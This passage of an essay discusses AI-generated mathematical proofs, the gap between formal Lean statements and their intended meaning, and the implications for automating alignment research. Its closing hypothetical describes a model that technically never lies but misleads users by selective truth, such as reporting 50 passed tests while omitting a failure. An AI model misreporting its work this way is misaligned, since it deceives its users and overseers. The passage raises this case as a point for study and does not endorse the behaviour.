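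AI systems can also choose the generalization. The OpenAI model thought of using weak measurable colourings, an idea unrelated to the large computer searches behind earlier progress. When Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, they started from ideas in a toy setting. Alpöge writes that the method "easily extends" to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of similar functions. The proof seems to work partly because of this wider family. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein introduces a guide to the argument for the original function alone, which still needs estimates about other members of the family.

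People may soon have little advantage over AI in finding the right generalization of a precise problem, but many alignment problems aren't precise yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is "especially optimistic" about automating alignment research that we can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because there may be no better check than having people think about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that is easier to evaluate, then using it to develop and test ways of evaluating conceptual research.

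This gives researchers a reason to prefer generalizations they can state formally. But it also makes it tempting to choose a formal problem that has lost what mattered about the original, because formal problems are easier to delegate and proofs look like progress even when they no longer bear on the original problem.

### Whether it was the right statement

A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to a given even number, it required their sum minus that number to be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore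 satisfied the faulty statement for every even number from 6 up. All six proof checkers accepted the proof, although 6 was the only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested that equals 3 + 3.

Mistranslation can also happen by accident. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports several mismatches between mathematical texts and their AI translations into Lean. In one, OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not match its written proof. The theorem may still be true, but checking the formal proof doesn't check the written one.

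Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about handling every possible case, but many important statements are short enough for people to read. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the October result on the Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake. The November proof runs to about 17 million lines, but nobody had to read them all to know what it proved. Rubinstein ran four separate machine checks on the proof and explained why its five final theorems match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization.

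Not all AI-generated proofs get this treatment. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains which tests people should run before relying on AI-generated code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run them on OpenAI's October release.

Mathematicians could recognize the right statement of the Riemann hypothesis because they had agreed on it for more than a century, but researchers have no agreed statement of "this model will not deceive its users". Suppose they define deception as asserting something that the model internally represents as false, and an AI system proves that a certain model never does this. The model could still mislead people by telling them only some of the truth, such as that a program passed 50 tests but not that it failed one. Checking the proof again wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone has to think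 of the case, or have an AI system search for it, and then decide that it counts as deception.
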